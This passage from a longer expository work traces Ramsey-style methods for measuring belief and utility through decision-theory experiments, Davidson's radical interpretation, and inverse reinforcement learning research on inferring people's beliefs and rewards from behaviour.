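*s* × [U(*x*₁) − U(6)] = *t* × [U(5) − U(2)] = *s* × [U(*x*₂) − U(*x*₁)]

The weight *s* cancels, so the step in utility from 6 years to *x*₁ must equal the step from *x*₁ to *x*₂. Further questions extend the sequence. The experimenter doesn't need to know *s* or *t*, and they don't have to be equal or add up to 1. They only have to stay the same from one question to the next. Under prospect theory, this requires the same event to bring the better outcome in every gamble, and the outcomes to be all gains or all losses.

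An experimenter can therefore measure utility without a neutral half-event. The event could be the success of a surgical operation, or even something described only as "probable". It need not be ethically neutral. If people value extra years differently depending on which of two diseases they have, the method still gives evenly spaced utilities for the second disease. But as Wakker and Deneffe point out, it then can't compare utilities across the two diseases, so it can't yield degrees of belief. Measuring belief still requires neutrality or some substitute for it.

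Wakker and Deneffe kept the answers of 41 of the 54 people in this experiment. Nine of the others had misunderstood or not finished the questions, and four had no answer to the last one that would make them indifferent. The people who remained did not know the exact chances of the diseases. Their average sequence was 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years, and the widening steps indicate diminishing marginal utility. The same people then said what certain number of years was as good as an even chance of two others, as in Ramsey's search for midpoints. If expected utility were correct, the two methods would agree:

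| Position between the lowest and highest outcomes in utility | Trade-off method | Sure outcome against an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 11.3 years | 10.1 years |
| One half | 17.0 years | 15.2 years |
| Three quarters | 23.1 years | 21.4 years |

The second method gave significantly lower numbers, as we would expect if an even chance weighs less than one half. A third method produced a much larger discrepancy. Twenty people considered a gamble between the longest life and 6 years, and stated the probability of the longest life that would make the gamble as good as *x*₁ for certain. Expected utility predicts an answer of 0.25, but the average was 0.535.

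In a second experiment, 36 people considered investments whose returns depended on an election. The trade-off and sure-outcome methods did not give significantly different results, but stated probabilities were again too high, averaging 0.36 instead of 0.25. Together, the experiments are good evidence against expected utility as a description of these people's answers. They don't directly show that the trade-off method gives the right utilities, because nobody has an independent measure to compare them with, so the argument that it does is algebraic.

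The method has practical drawbacks too. All the outcomes in these experiments were imaginary. Sixteen people added the same amount at every step, which could mean their utility was linear or they had found an easy way to answer. Because each question builds on the last answer, errors accumulate, as they did in the Stanford experiment. Wakker and Deneffe estimate that the error in the ninth answer would typically be three times the error in the first.

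### Equally likely events without a coin

Some researchers have since reversed Ramsey's order, extending his swap test to measure belief before utility. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning $100 if tomorrow's temperature is below 18 degrees and winning $100 if it is 18 or higher. If the person's degrees of belief in the two outcomes add up to 1, each must be one half. The experimenter then looks for a temperature that splits the lower range into two parts the person finds equally attractive to bet on. If that temperature is 15 degrees, the person's degree of belief that tomorrow will be colder than 15 is 0.25. Further splits give smaller probabilities.

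Decision theorists call two events *exchangeable* if a person doesn't mind swapping the prizes attached to them. Because the method relies only on the person being indifferent between two bets, it doesn't require measuring utility, and unequal decision weights for good and bad outcomes don't distort its results. But in bets on temperature, money must be worth the same to the person whatever the temperature turns out to be, so an assumption very like ethical neutrality remains.

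In an experiment with this method, Baillon (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, found that comparing temperatures only with other temperatures avoids a bias that can arise from using a coin as the standard. Some people prefer to bet on events whose workings they know. Someone might think that a coin landing heads and the temperature in a distant city exceeding a certain value each have an even chance, but still prefer to bet on the coin. An experimenter who used the coin as the standard would then underestimate the person's belief about the temperature.

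The method is limited because the measured probabilities may not be additive. Suppose the upper range splits at 21 degrees. The middle range, from 15 to 21, then has a measured probability of one half, as do the two outer ranges together. A person with additive beliefs should be indifferent between betting on the middle range and betting on the outer ranges. Anyone who clearly prefers one of these bets does not have the probabilities inferred from the splits.

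Mohammed Abdellaoui, Aurélien Baillon, Lætitia Placido and Peter Wakker build on exchangeable events in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (2011). They first find a person's subjective probabilities within one source of uncertainty, such as the weather in one city, and then estimate a separate curve for each source that turns those probabilities into decision weights. A person might give an even chance a weight of 0.42 for a coin and 0.35 for foreign weather, even though they consider both equally likely. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) measure such weights without assuming a formula like Tversky and Kahneman's, by looking for midpoints between weights much as Ramsey looked for midpoints between utilities.

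Utility might also differ between sources of uncertainty. That would be a serious problem for Ramsey's method, which uses utilities measured with a coin to measure beliefs about trains. In *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues extended the trade-off method so that researchers can test whether utility is the same for known and unknown probabilities.

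The exchangeable-events method shares a weakness with the Stanford and trade-off procedures. Each answer determines the next question, so people who notice this may misreport now to get better bets later. Cerroni, Notaro and Shaw designed a laboratory experiment to examine this possibility in *Eliciting and estimating valid subjective probabilities*.

### Paying people to state a probability

Many experimenters now ask people for a probability and pay them by a *scoring rule*, a formula that rewards accuracy. In a common version, someone who reports a probability *r* receives 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it does not, in dollars or some larger unit. A person with linear utility earns the most on average by reporting their actual degree of belief.

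Curved utility distorts the probabilities people report. If utility is the square root of the payment, someone with a degree of belief of 0.8 does best by reporting about 0.74, because a report closer to one half makes the two possible payments more equal. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) point out in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* that, in theory, inferring beliefs from reports therefore requires either strong assumptions or an adjustment to the reports. One way to adjust them is to measure utility first, as Ramsey proposed.

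Small payments do not always remove the need for an ethically neutral event. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler 1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 2012) shows that utility can still affect the results when a person has other stakes in the event. For example, suppose a business owner will have $40,000 if she wins a contract and $10,000 if she does not. Her utility is the square root of her wealth, and she thinks the two outcomes equally likely. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to her if she loses the contract. She will therefore pay only about 33¢ for a ticket that returns $1 if she wins it, and an experimenter will infer a degree of belief of one third, however small the bet. A die marked with nonsense syllables avoids this problem because nobody's fortune depends on how it lands.

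Another approach is to reward people with chances of winning a fixed prize. The scoring rule stays the same, but 1 − (1 − *r*)² and 1 − *r*² are now probabilities of getting, say, $20. Since the only possible outcomes are $20 and nothing, the curvature of utility between them doesn't matter. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should report their actual degree of belief. But the method requires people to trust the stated chances, which Ramsey wanted to avoid.

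It also fails if the prize is worth more when the event happens. Money is worth three times as much to the woman with the paralysed husband if he recovers. If she believes in his recovery to degree 0.75, her best report is (0.75 × 3) / (0.75 × 3 + 0.25), or 0.9, the same wrong answer that an experimenter would have inferred from her insurance.

Even when the theory's conditions hold, people may not respond as it predicts. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested payment in lottery chances and found that telling people about the incentives made their reports less truthful. The false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. When people chose directly among the pairs of winning chances that the scoring rule offers, most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning.

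Experimenters may therefore get more honest reports by leaving out the details of the payment, but those reports then depend less on incentives and more on people's willingness to say what they think.

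## What did Davidson take from the method for understanding speech?

Experimenters use words to offer gambles or ask for probabilities, and they assume that the other person understands those words as they do. A person's choice between gambles depends on what the person believes, wants, and takes the descriptions to mean. Davidson came to treat this last factor as a third unknown. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a collection of essays from 1980 to 2001, he argues that the subject of such an experiment in effect chooses between sentences.

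Suppose someone learning English thinks "unless" means "if". Offered a choice between "$10 unless it rains" and "$10 if this coin lands heads", they choose the first because they expect rain. The experimenter concludes that they expect a dry day. In the Stanford experiment, the student whose results changed most between sessions had some difficulty with the language, although nobody established that this caused the change.

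Offering someone objects instead of verbal descriptions still doesn't show why he chooses one over the other. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson imagined a man who takes an apple when offered an apple and a pear. The man may prefer apples, or he may prefer red things, the thing on his left, or whatever looks more expensive. Davidson concluded that the standard tests of decision theory need a theory of what the subject's words mean.

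Davidson's former collaborator Suppes disagreed, arguing in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (1985) that the apple poses an ordinary problem of experimental design. He pointed out that physicists also have to rule out rival causes of what they observe, and that psychologists study the food preferences of animals that cannot speak. Demanding a full theory of how subjects interpret their instructions, he said, would be asking for "science made in heaven and not on earth". This seems right about experiments with dice and small change, where a few practice rounds will expose most misunderstandings. But his reply doesn't help someone who wants to know what an unfamiliar speaker thinks about politics or next month's weather, because only the speaker's words distinguish one such thought from another.

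### Holding belief fixed to find meaning

Davidson arrived at Ramsey's method independently. In an interview in the same collection, he calls it a "little discovery" that turned out to be a rediscovery, and says Suppes saw its potential sooner than he did. He also says that working on decision theory taught him what a serious theory looks like. Without it, he says, he might not have appreciated the logician Alfred Tarski's theory of truth, which became the basis of his account of meaning. In *Memories of Donald Davidson*, Suppes (2006) also assumed that their years of joint work had influenced Davidson's later ideas about belief, desire and meaning.

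Those ideas concern what Davidson called *radical interpretation*, the task of understanding a speaker without knowing in advance what the speaker means, believes or wants. In its first version, the interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. Suppose a speaker holds "Es regnet" true whenever it is raining nearby. The speaker may mean that it is raining and be right, or may mean that it is snowing and mistake rain for snow. Both descriptions fit the evidence, just as degrees of belief of 0.40 and 0.63 both fitted the same bet on rain.

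The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things and mostly consistent. Davidson and the philosopher W. V. Quine called this the *principle of charity*, following Neil Wilson. On this assumption, "Es regnet" means that it is raining.

| | Ramsey's experimenter | Davidson's interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Observes | Choices between gambles | Sentences the speaker holds true |
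| Must separate | Belief and utility | Belief and meaning |
| Holds fixed | A degree of belief of one half in a neutral event | The speaker's beliefs, as mostly true and consistent |
| Finds first | Utilities | Meanings |
| Finds next | All other degrees of belief | The speaker's particular beliefs, including mistakes |

Davidson admitted that the parallel is imperfect. Ramsey could fix one degree of belief exactly from preferences alone, but an interpreter has no equivalent method. Charity implies that most of a speaker's plain beliefs are true, but not which ones. Davidson could offer only rough guidance, for example that agreement about what anyone can see matters more than agreement about what is hidden or inferred. Different interpretations will therefore fit the same evidence if interpreters make matching changes to the beliefs they attribute to the speaker. He thought this no more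 troubling than measuring weight in either grams or ounces.

A particular coin can fail the swap test, so the Stanford team could reject ordinary coins and dice without giving up the theory. An interpreter, by contrast, will keep the assumption of charity and change any translations that make a speaker wrong about nearly everything. Davidson thought there was no alternative, because we would have no reason to say that a creature had beliefs if its attitudes formed no intelligible pattern. He came to doubt that "policy" was the right word for charity, because interpreters have no other policy to choose. Charity therefore resembles the expected-utility rule, which Ramsey also assumed before taking any measurement, more than it resembles the neutral half-event.

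### Preferring one sentence true

Davidson then combined the two problems, because neither decision theory nor an account of meaning can come first. Decision theory requires an account of meaning because the experimenter has to know what the options are. An account of meaning requires degrees of belief because much of what a word like "infection" means to a speaker depends on what the speaker counts as evidence for an infection. Knowing which sentences the speaker holds true is not enough to discover this. An interpreter can do so only by seeing how far the speaker's confidence in one sentence rises with confidence in another.

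In "Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action" (1980), Davidson proposed working out what a speaker believes, wants and means from a single kind of evidence, the speaker's preference for one sentence being true rather than another. An interpreter could in principle know that a speaker has this preference without understanding either sentence.

The interpreter can't use Ramsey's gambles at this stage. To offer "a horse if the coin lands heads", the interpreter has to convey that the coin will determine who gets the horse, which requires a shared language. The coin must also have no value in itself, and the thought of winning the horse must not affect how likely heads seems. Experimenters can look for situations that meet these conditions, but Davidson wanted a theory that covered everything a person says, so it could not be limited to those situations.

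He turned instead to the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, who had objected to Ramsey's imagined experimenter. Jeffrey assigned both utilities and degrees of belief to propositions, and Davidson assigned them to sentences. If *s* and *t* cannot both be true, the central rule is

U(*s* or *t*) = [B(*s*) × U(*s*) + B(*t*) × U(*t*)] / [B(*s*) + B(*t*)]

The utility of a sentence is thus the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose a person is considering the sentence "I bet a dollar", where the bet is that the next card will be a club. If the sentence's being true would be worth 5 to the person with a club and −1 without one, and the person's degree of belief in a club is one quarter, the sentence has a utility of 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 1, or 0.5. Risk is still involved, but nobody has to describe a gamble, and the person may care whether the card is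 a club for reasons other than the bet.

### Finding "not both"

An interpreter can use one consequence of the rule. "It will snow or it won't" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens, and nobody cares whether it is true. Its utility is the weighted average of the utilities of "it will snow" and "it won't snow". An average can't be lower than both numbers or higher than both. So a person may prefer a sentence or its negation to a tautology, but not both.

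This lets the interpreter identify a first piece of vocabulary. Suppose the speaker's language has some way of joining two sentences, written here as O, and that the truth of the whole depends only on the truth of its parts. If O means "not both", then:

1. "S O S" means "not both S and S", which is the same as "not S".
2. With X standing for "T O U", "X O X" means "not X".
3. "X O (X O X)" means "not both X and not X", so it is a tautology.

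The interpreter doesn't yet know any of this, but can check whether the speaker's preferences fit. The speaker should not prefer both S and "S O S" to the long sentence in the third step, or prefer the long sentence to both of them. Davidson showed that if this holds for every sentence S, and the speaker isn't indifferent between all sentences of the form "S O S", then O must mean "not both".

"And" fails the test, for example. If O meant "and", "S O S" would mean S, and the long sentence would mean "T and U". Anyone who preferred S to the long sentence would also prefer "S O S" to it. "If and only if" also fails, because "S if and only if S" is always true, so the speaker would be indifferent between all such sentences.

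Logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" in terms of "not both", so once an interpreter has identified O as the speaker's word for "not both", they can identify the speaker's words for the other three. For example, if adding a particle to any sentence S always produces a sentence that the speaker values exactly as much as "S O S", the particle means "not".

### From preferences to probabilities and meanings

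The interpreter can now recognise negations and tautologies, and so measure belief. If tautologies have a utility of 0, the averaging rule gives

B(*s*) × U(*s*) + [1 − B(*s*)] × U(not *s*) = 0

and solving for the belief gives

B(*s*) = −U(not *s*) / [U(*s*) − U(not *s*)]

In Davidson's example, a person would be equally pleased to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow or that they will find a quarter in the street, so both sentences have the same utility, say 1. Peace has no higher utility than the quarter because utility here measures how welcome the truth of a sentence would be given the person's present expectations, and they already expect peace. The utilities of the two negations differ greatly, and so do the degrees of belief. If a nuclear war has a utility of −9,999, the degree of belief in peace is 9,999 / 10,000, or 0.9999. If not finding a quarter has a utility of −0.001,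 the degree of belief in finding one is about 0.001.

This reverses Ramsey's starting point, which was a proposition the person does not care about. For such a proposition, both utilities are 0, so this formula yields no value. The interpreter therefore has to start with things the person does care about and use compound sentences to work out the probability for the coin.

Without a neutral event, a speaker's preferences don't determine a unique set of degrees of belief. Suppose the formula gives a degree of belief of 0.5 in a sentence with a utility of 1, whose negation has a utility of −1. A degree of belief of 0.6, with utilities of about 0.83 and −1.25, satisfies the same equation. The interpreter can make this change throughout the language by multiplying each sentence's degree of belief by 1 + 0.2U, where U is its original utility, and dividing its utility by the same number. The speaker's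 preferences stay the same as long as no sentence had a utility of −5 or lower. Davidson welcomed this looseness as similar to the looseness he had accepted in interpretation. But his comparison with grams and ounces doesn't fit here, because those are two records of the same weight, whereas someone who believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain differs from someone who believes it to degree 0.5.

Once the interpreter knows how strongly a speaker believes each sentence, the interpreter looks at what changes those degrees of belief. If the speaker's confidence in a sentence rises when it rains nearby, is lower when the rain is hard to see, and approaches 1 in a downpour, the sentence probably means that it is raining. Accepting another sentence that seems to mean "there is a patter on the roof" should raise the speaker's confidence in the first. If it doesn't, at least one of the translations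 needs revising.

The interpreter works out the speaker's grammar from patterns of inference. If a speaker who accepts "*a* = *b*" and "*a* is F" always accepts "*b* is F" too, whatever F may be, the interpreter has found the sign for identity. The interpreter turns last to sentences about things that nobody can see, and interprets them through what the speaker treats as evidence for them. The result is a theory, modelled on Tarski's, that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. Someone who has that theory and the speaker's degrees of belief and utilities also knows what the speaker thinks and wants.

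### Does anyone understand speech this way?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that radical interpretation is a false account of how linguists study new languages and how children learn their first. They also objected that it leaves out most of the available evidence, including Chomsky's evidence that much of grammar is inborn.

Davidson agreed that nobody learns a language by his procedure, and said he had never meant to describe how people do it. He wanted to know which features of thought and speech make them intelligible to others. He replied that even if we were all born speaking English or Polish, there would still be a question about how we understand one another. He regarded the procedure as an informal proof that preferences between sentences, and the circumstances that cause those preferences, contain enough information to determine the rest.

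The reply answers the charge of bad psychology, but it also limits what the theory can establish. A proof that some evidence would be enough does not show that meaning depends on that evidence. The proof also applies only to an ideal speaker. Davidson acknowledged that the formal theory presupposes perfect logic, has no place for irrationality and doesn't describe how people change their minds. With real speakers, the interpreter has to compensate with "large doses" of charity.

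### Why Davidson stopped experimenting

Davidson's confidence that people are broadly consistent came partly from experiments. In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), he described experiments with Merrill Carlsmith in which people chose repeatedly between the same options. Lee quotes his account in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology* (2010). Some people's preferences were circular at first, but the circles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent. They had received no reward or feedback, so the act of choosing had itself changed their later choices. Circular choices had also become rarer from session to session in Davidson's work with Marschak.

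Davidson concluded that a static theory like Ramsey's could not predict choices accurately even under the most carefully controlled conditions. But when he combined all the sessions and took the option each person chose more often as their real preference, almost no inconsistencies remained. People seemed to have had consistent values from the start and become better at acting on them. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and "gave up [his] career as an experimental psychologist".

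Davidson also concluded that a fair degree of consistency is part of what it is to have preferences, since we cannot make good sense of them except against a background of coherent attitudes. The experiment had shown him how easily an observer can find a rational pattern in choices, and if inconsistencies fade with repetition, we tend to say that they were only apparent. He compared this to measuring weight. If measurements showed that A was heavier than B, B heavier than C, and C heavier than A, we would blame the scales, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that would convince us otherwise.

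Lee points out that Davidson had changed his mind. In their 1957 book, Davidson and Suppes had treated consistency as a simplifying assumption that observation could refute. If predictions failed, experimenters would have to revise either the theory or how they applied it. Lee argues that the results with Carlsmith gave Davidson no reason to abandon that attitude, since growing consistency supports the assumption, at least in the longer run.

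The results seem to be ordinary evidence. Combining sessions can't create consistency where there is none, because someone who chose at random would still make many circular choices. Davidson could reply that such a person would have no preferences, rather than circular ones. That is plausible for random choices, but not for inconsistencies that follow a rule.

Kahneman and Tversky later found inconsistencies of that kind. People predictably reverse their preferences when an experimenter describes the same gamble in terms of losses instead of gains. According to Lee, Davidson never responded to this research directly, though in the 1980s he allowed that a mind might have partly independent compartments that conflict with each other.

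The finding is especially awkward for the unified theory. Davidson assigned utilities to sentences, so he could record that a person prefers one wording to another, but his axioms require logically equivalent sentences to have the same utility. An interpreter who sees such a reversal must decide whether the person understood the two descriptions differently or understood them alike and chose inconsistently, but cannot tell which from the preferences alone.

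## In what sense does the method anticipate inferring beliefs and rewards together?

Machine learning researchers ran into the problem of two unknowns when they tried to infer what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each situation or action according to how good it is for an agent, and a program learns by trial and error to earn a high total. The numbers are easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw) but much harder for scrambling an egg. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a program infers the reward function, the counterpart of a person's utility, from that person's behaviour.

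*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this field together with a branch of economics that infers preferences in almost the same way. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved route recommendations by 16 to 24 percent.

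People's actions also depend on what they expect to result. Researchers often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's degrees of belief match the actual probabilities. Mosteller and Nogee made the same assumption about their poker-dice players. This leaves only the rewards to infer, but it makes mistaken beliefs look like unusual preferences. For example, a driver who takes a slow road because she wrongly thinks the motorway is closed will seem to like slow roads.

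### A walk past a café

Suppose a hungry woman walks past a café where lunch has a utility of 6 for her. She is heading for another café that may be closed, in which case she will get no lunch, with a utility of 0. Leaving aside the effort of walking, she should walk on if *p* × V is more than 6, where *p* is her degree of belief that the far café is open and V is the utility of lunch there.

A belief of 0.9 and a value of 7 explain her walk (0.9 × 7 = 6.3), but a belief of 0.4 and a value of 16 also explain it (0.4 × 16 = 6.4). In the first case she likes the far café slightly better and is nearly sure it is open. In the second she likes it far more but thinks it is probably closed.

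Ramsey would have asked her to choose between a guaranteed lunch at the near café and a fair coin toss that gives her either lunch at the far café or no lunch. If she is indifferent, and the coin is a neutral half-event, then 6 = ½ × V, so V is 12. Both of the earlier explanations are therefore wrong. Since she set out for the far café, 12*p* must be more than 6, so her degree of belief that it is open exceeds 0.5. To find the exact figure, the experimenter could look for a guaranteed lunch that she values exactly as much as setting out for the far café. If that lunch has a utility of 9, her degree of belief is 9/12, or 0.75.

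### Inferring both at once

A program that can only watch a person may still infer her beliefs and rewards together. The researcher gives the program a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each combination of beliefs and rewards before any observations, and a model of choice, which gives the probability of each action under each combination. After observing an action, the program applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each combination's prior probability by the probability of the observed action under that combination, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

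The usual model of choice is the *softmax* rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of α times its expected utility. If α is 0, the person chooses at random, and as α grows, the person chooses the best option more and more reliably. Here are the calculations for the woman if α is 1 and the prior gives each of four combinations a probability of 0.25:

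| Belief that the far café is open | Value of lunch there | Expected utility of walking on | Probability that she walks on | Probability of the combination after she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 6.3 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 6.4 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 14.4 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 2.8 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Her walk almost rules out a weak belief combined with a low value. It also links the belief to the value. If the value is 7, she almost certainly has the stronger belief, but if it is 16, the weaker belief remains quite plausible. But the walk barely separates the two explanations we started with. If the researcher had thought the first twice as likely as the second beforehand, it would still be nearly twice as likely afterwards. Ramsey would have asked another question to separate them, but the program relies on its prior.

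### Restaurants and food trucks

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applied this kind of inference to an imaginary person walking around a small map of restaurants. The program allowed for false beliefs, random errors and temptation. It modelled temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, which can make someone prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

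In one scene, the character takes a long route to a vegetarian café instead of a shorter one that passes a doughnut shop. The character may be avoiding temptation. But if the long route also passes a noodle shop that is closed today, the character may have wanted noodles and believed the shop was open. The program gave each explanation a probability. The walk is evidence of how much the character likes noodles only if the character believed the noodle shop was open.

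In another test, the character chose doughnuts twice and the vegetarian café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the character really preferred the vegetarian café, because temptation explained the doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 percent agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. These experiments show that the program's inferences are somewhat like those of human onlookers. They can't show that it finds people's real preferences, since the character had none. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard.

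Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) ran a larger comparison of the same kind in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In a typical scene, a student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look at a parking space behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most onlookers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck, although none appears in the scene.

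Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenes. The program's inferences correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A simpler program, which assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, had correlations of 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs, so this assumption made inferences about desires worse too. But a set of rules based only on the student's movements did about as well as the first program on beliefs, at 0.77, but worse on desires, at 0.62.

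The program could compare desires partly because it assumed that every step reduced utility by the same small amount. As with Ramsey's traveller at the crossroads, the observer has to know how much the person dislikes walking.

In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues told people which food the character preferred and asked them to work out where three hidden food carts were. Because people knew the character's desires, they could infer what it had seen, and the program's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a similar formula but assumes that the character knows everything about its surroundings, so an observer has to infer only the character's goal and any facts the observer can't see.

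### Starting from known rewards

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, reversed Ramsey's order. They used people's actions in tasks with known rewards to infer what those people believed about how the controls worked, then used those beliefs to infer what people wanted in new tasks.

Someone who steers a spacecraft badly in a video game may have the right goal but underestimate how long the craft will keep drifting. A program that assumes the player understands the physics will infer the wrong goal. In simulations, standard inverse reinforcement learning made this mistake, but it inferred accurate rewards when Reddy and colleagues gave it the beliefs their method had recovered. They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than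 the game's real physics did, and a program could use them to help the players land.

One task is not enough to infer a player's beliefs, because the player's actions in a single task always fit the belief that whatever the player does will lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks, and sometimes also assumed that the players' beliefs were not too far from the truth. In principle their method can work with unknown rewards, but they found that not knowing the rewards usually made the right beliefs too difficult to recover.

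Rawat and Rust describe a recent study of professional tennis players that also starts from known rewards. The researchers assumed that a server gains 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They also placed some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, which let them infer how likely servers thought they were to win by aiming in each direction.

A known reward can therefore partly replace Ramsey's neutral half-event, and it suits games, where the scoring rules are known. But the researcher still has to assume that the players care only about the score. Someone playing Lunar Lander might be experimenting with the engines, and a tennis player might be saving energy for the next game. Ramsey could at least test whether a person thought heads as likely as tails before using the coin.

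### How much can behaviour reveal?

Knowing a person's beliefs still doesn't determine the rewards. Let *h* be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and let *d* be the factor by which the person discounts the next step. The following change leaves the person's behaviour the same:

new reward = old reward + *d* × (expected *h* of the next situation) − *h* of the present situation

Suppose the woman believes to degree 0.9 that the far café is open, values lunch there at 7, and doesn't discount the next step. Let *h* be 7 for arriving at the open café and 0 everywhere else. The new reward function gives her 6.3 (0.9 × 7) for setting out and nothing for eating, because subtracting *h* cancels the 7 for lunch. It predicts the same choice as before, but as though she enjoyed the walk rather than the lunch.

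But the two reward functions predict different behaviour if the probabilities change. If she learns that the far café now opens only half the time, the original reward function gives lunch there an expected value of 3.5 and predicts that she will stop at the near café. The new one still gives her 6.3 for setting out, so it predicts that she will walk on. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem, which holds however much behaviour a researcher collects under the same probabilities.

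Observing people under different probabilities can help identify their rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards, except for an added constant, if the researcher knows the probabilities in both. Researchers can instead assume that they know the reward for one action in each situation. If that assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while giving wrong rewards and wrong predictions about new circumstances. Savage's assumption that prizes have the same utility in every state had the same weakness.

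If beliefs are unknown too, the gap is much larger. With 10 situations and 3 possible actions in each, behaviour gives 20 independent numbers. By Rawat and Rust's count, the beliefs, rewards and discount factor together contain 321. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore examines what an AI system might do in new circumstances given all the sets of beliefs about how the world works that fit its past behaviour, rather than trying to identify a single set.

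Asking better questions helps only if each answer is informative enough. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated choosers whose beliefs and utilities he knew, then tried to infer both from their choices. Choices between uncertain options showed how closely a chooser followed expected utility, but barely separated beliefs from utilities. Helzner then replaced some of these choices with choices between lotteries with stated probabilities, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed. In theory, enough lottery choices will determine the utilities. With a realistic number, they narrowed the range of uncertainty about utilities by less than 1 percent.

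Ramsey's method might not do as badly, because Helzner did not choose the lotteries to be as informative as possible. The Stanford experimenters adjusted each offer to close in on the point where a student switched, so a few choices could locate a utility to within a cent or two.

### When nobody knows how the person errs

These studies assume that people choose sensibly apart from random errors or specified weaknesses such as temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They explained a person's behaviour with a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases. They also assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

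Any reward function then fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a planner might produce exactly these actions whatever the person wants. We might hope to exclude such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could express an explanation, and found that three absurd ones are among the simplest:

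- The person wants nothing and just acts this way.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing.
- The person wants, at every moment, not to do what they are doing, and always chooses the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that reversing both parts of the true explanation gives another about as simple. The woman might love the far café and choose well, or hate it and choose badly. Both explanations predict every step she takes, but a machine that acted on the second would try to stop her from reaching the café. They concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational, and that behaviour alone can't supply them.

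Critics have pointed out that Armstrong and Mindermann gave only informal reasons for thinking that the true explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. The shortest program that reproduces everything a person does might contain something like desires and planning. The counter-argument is that a true explanation must also distinguish mistakes from successes, which takes information that behaviour doesn't contain. Neither side has proved its case.

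The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss. It needs only a couple of extra minus signs, and whether that makes it longer or shorter depends on the programming language. Critics reply that physicists could also reverse parts of their theories in ways that cancel out, yet simplicity works well enough in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by one of the paper's two authors, says that physicists can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions. This seems a good answer, because two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can still lead a helpful machine to do opposite things.

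Most practical responses accept the result and add an assumption. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards, as Reddy and colleagues did. Earlier, Evans and colleagues allowed only a short list of possible biases. Ramsey's assumption was that people follow the expected-utility rule, and Davidson's was that speakers are mostly right and consistent.

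Ramsey's method would measure the woman's degrees of belief correctly even if she always chose the option she considered worst. An experimenter would record all her utilities with the wrong sign, but the belief formula divides one difference in utility by another, so the two errors cancel. The method fails completely only if her choices have no regular connection with what she believes and wants.

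### Shared structure without a documented debt

| | Ramsey's experimenter | A program that infers beliefs and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | The experimenter designs each gamble. | The program usually has to use whatever people happen to do. |
| Starting point | A neutral half-event | A prior, or tasks with known rewards |
| Order | Utilities first, then beliefs | Both together, or beliefs first if rewards are known |
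| Rule of choice | Expected utility without error | Usually expected utility with random errors, sometimes with specified biases |
| Result | One number for each belief and utility | A probability for each possible explanation |

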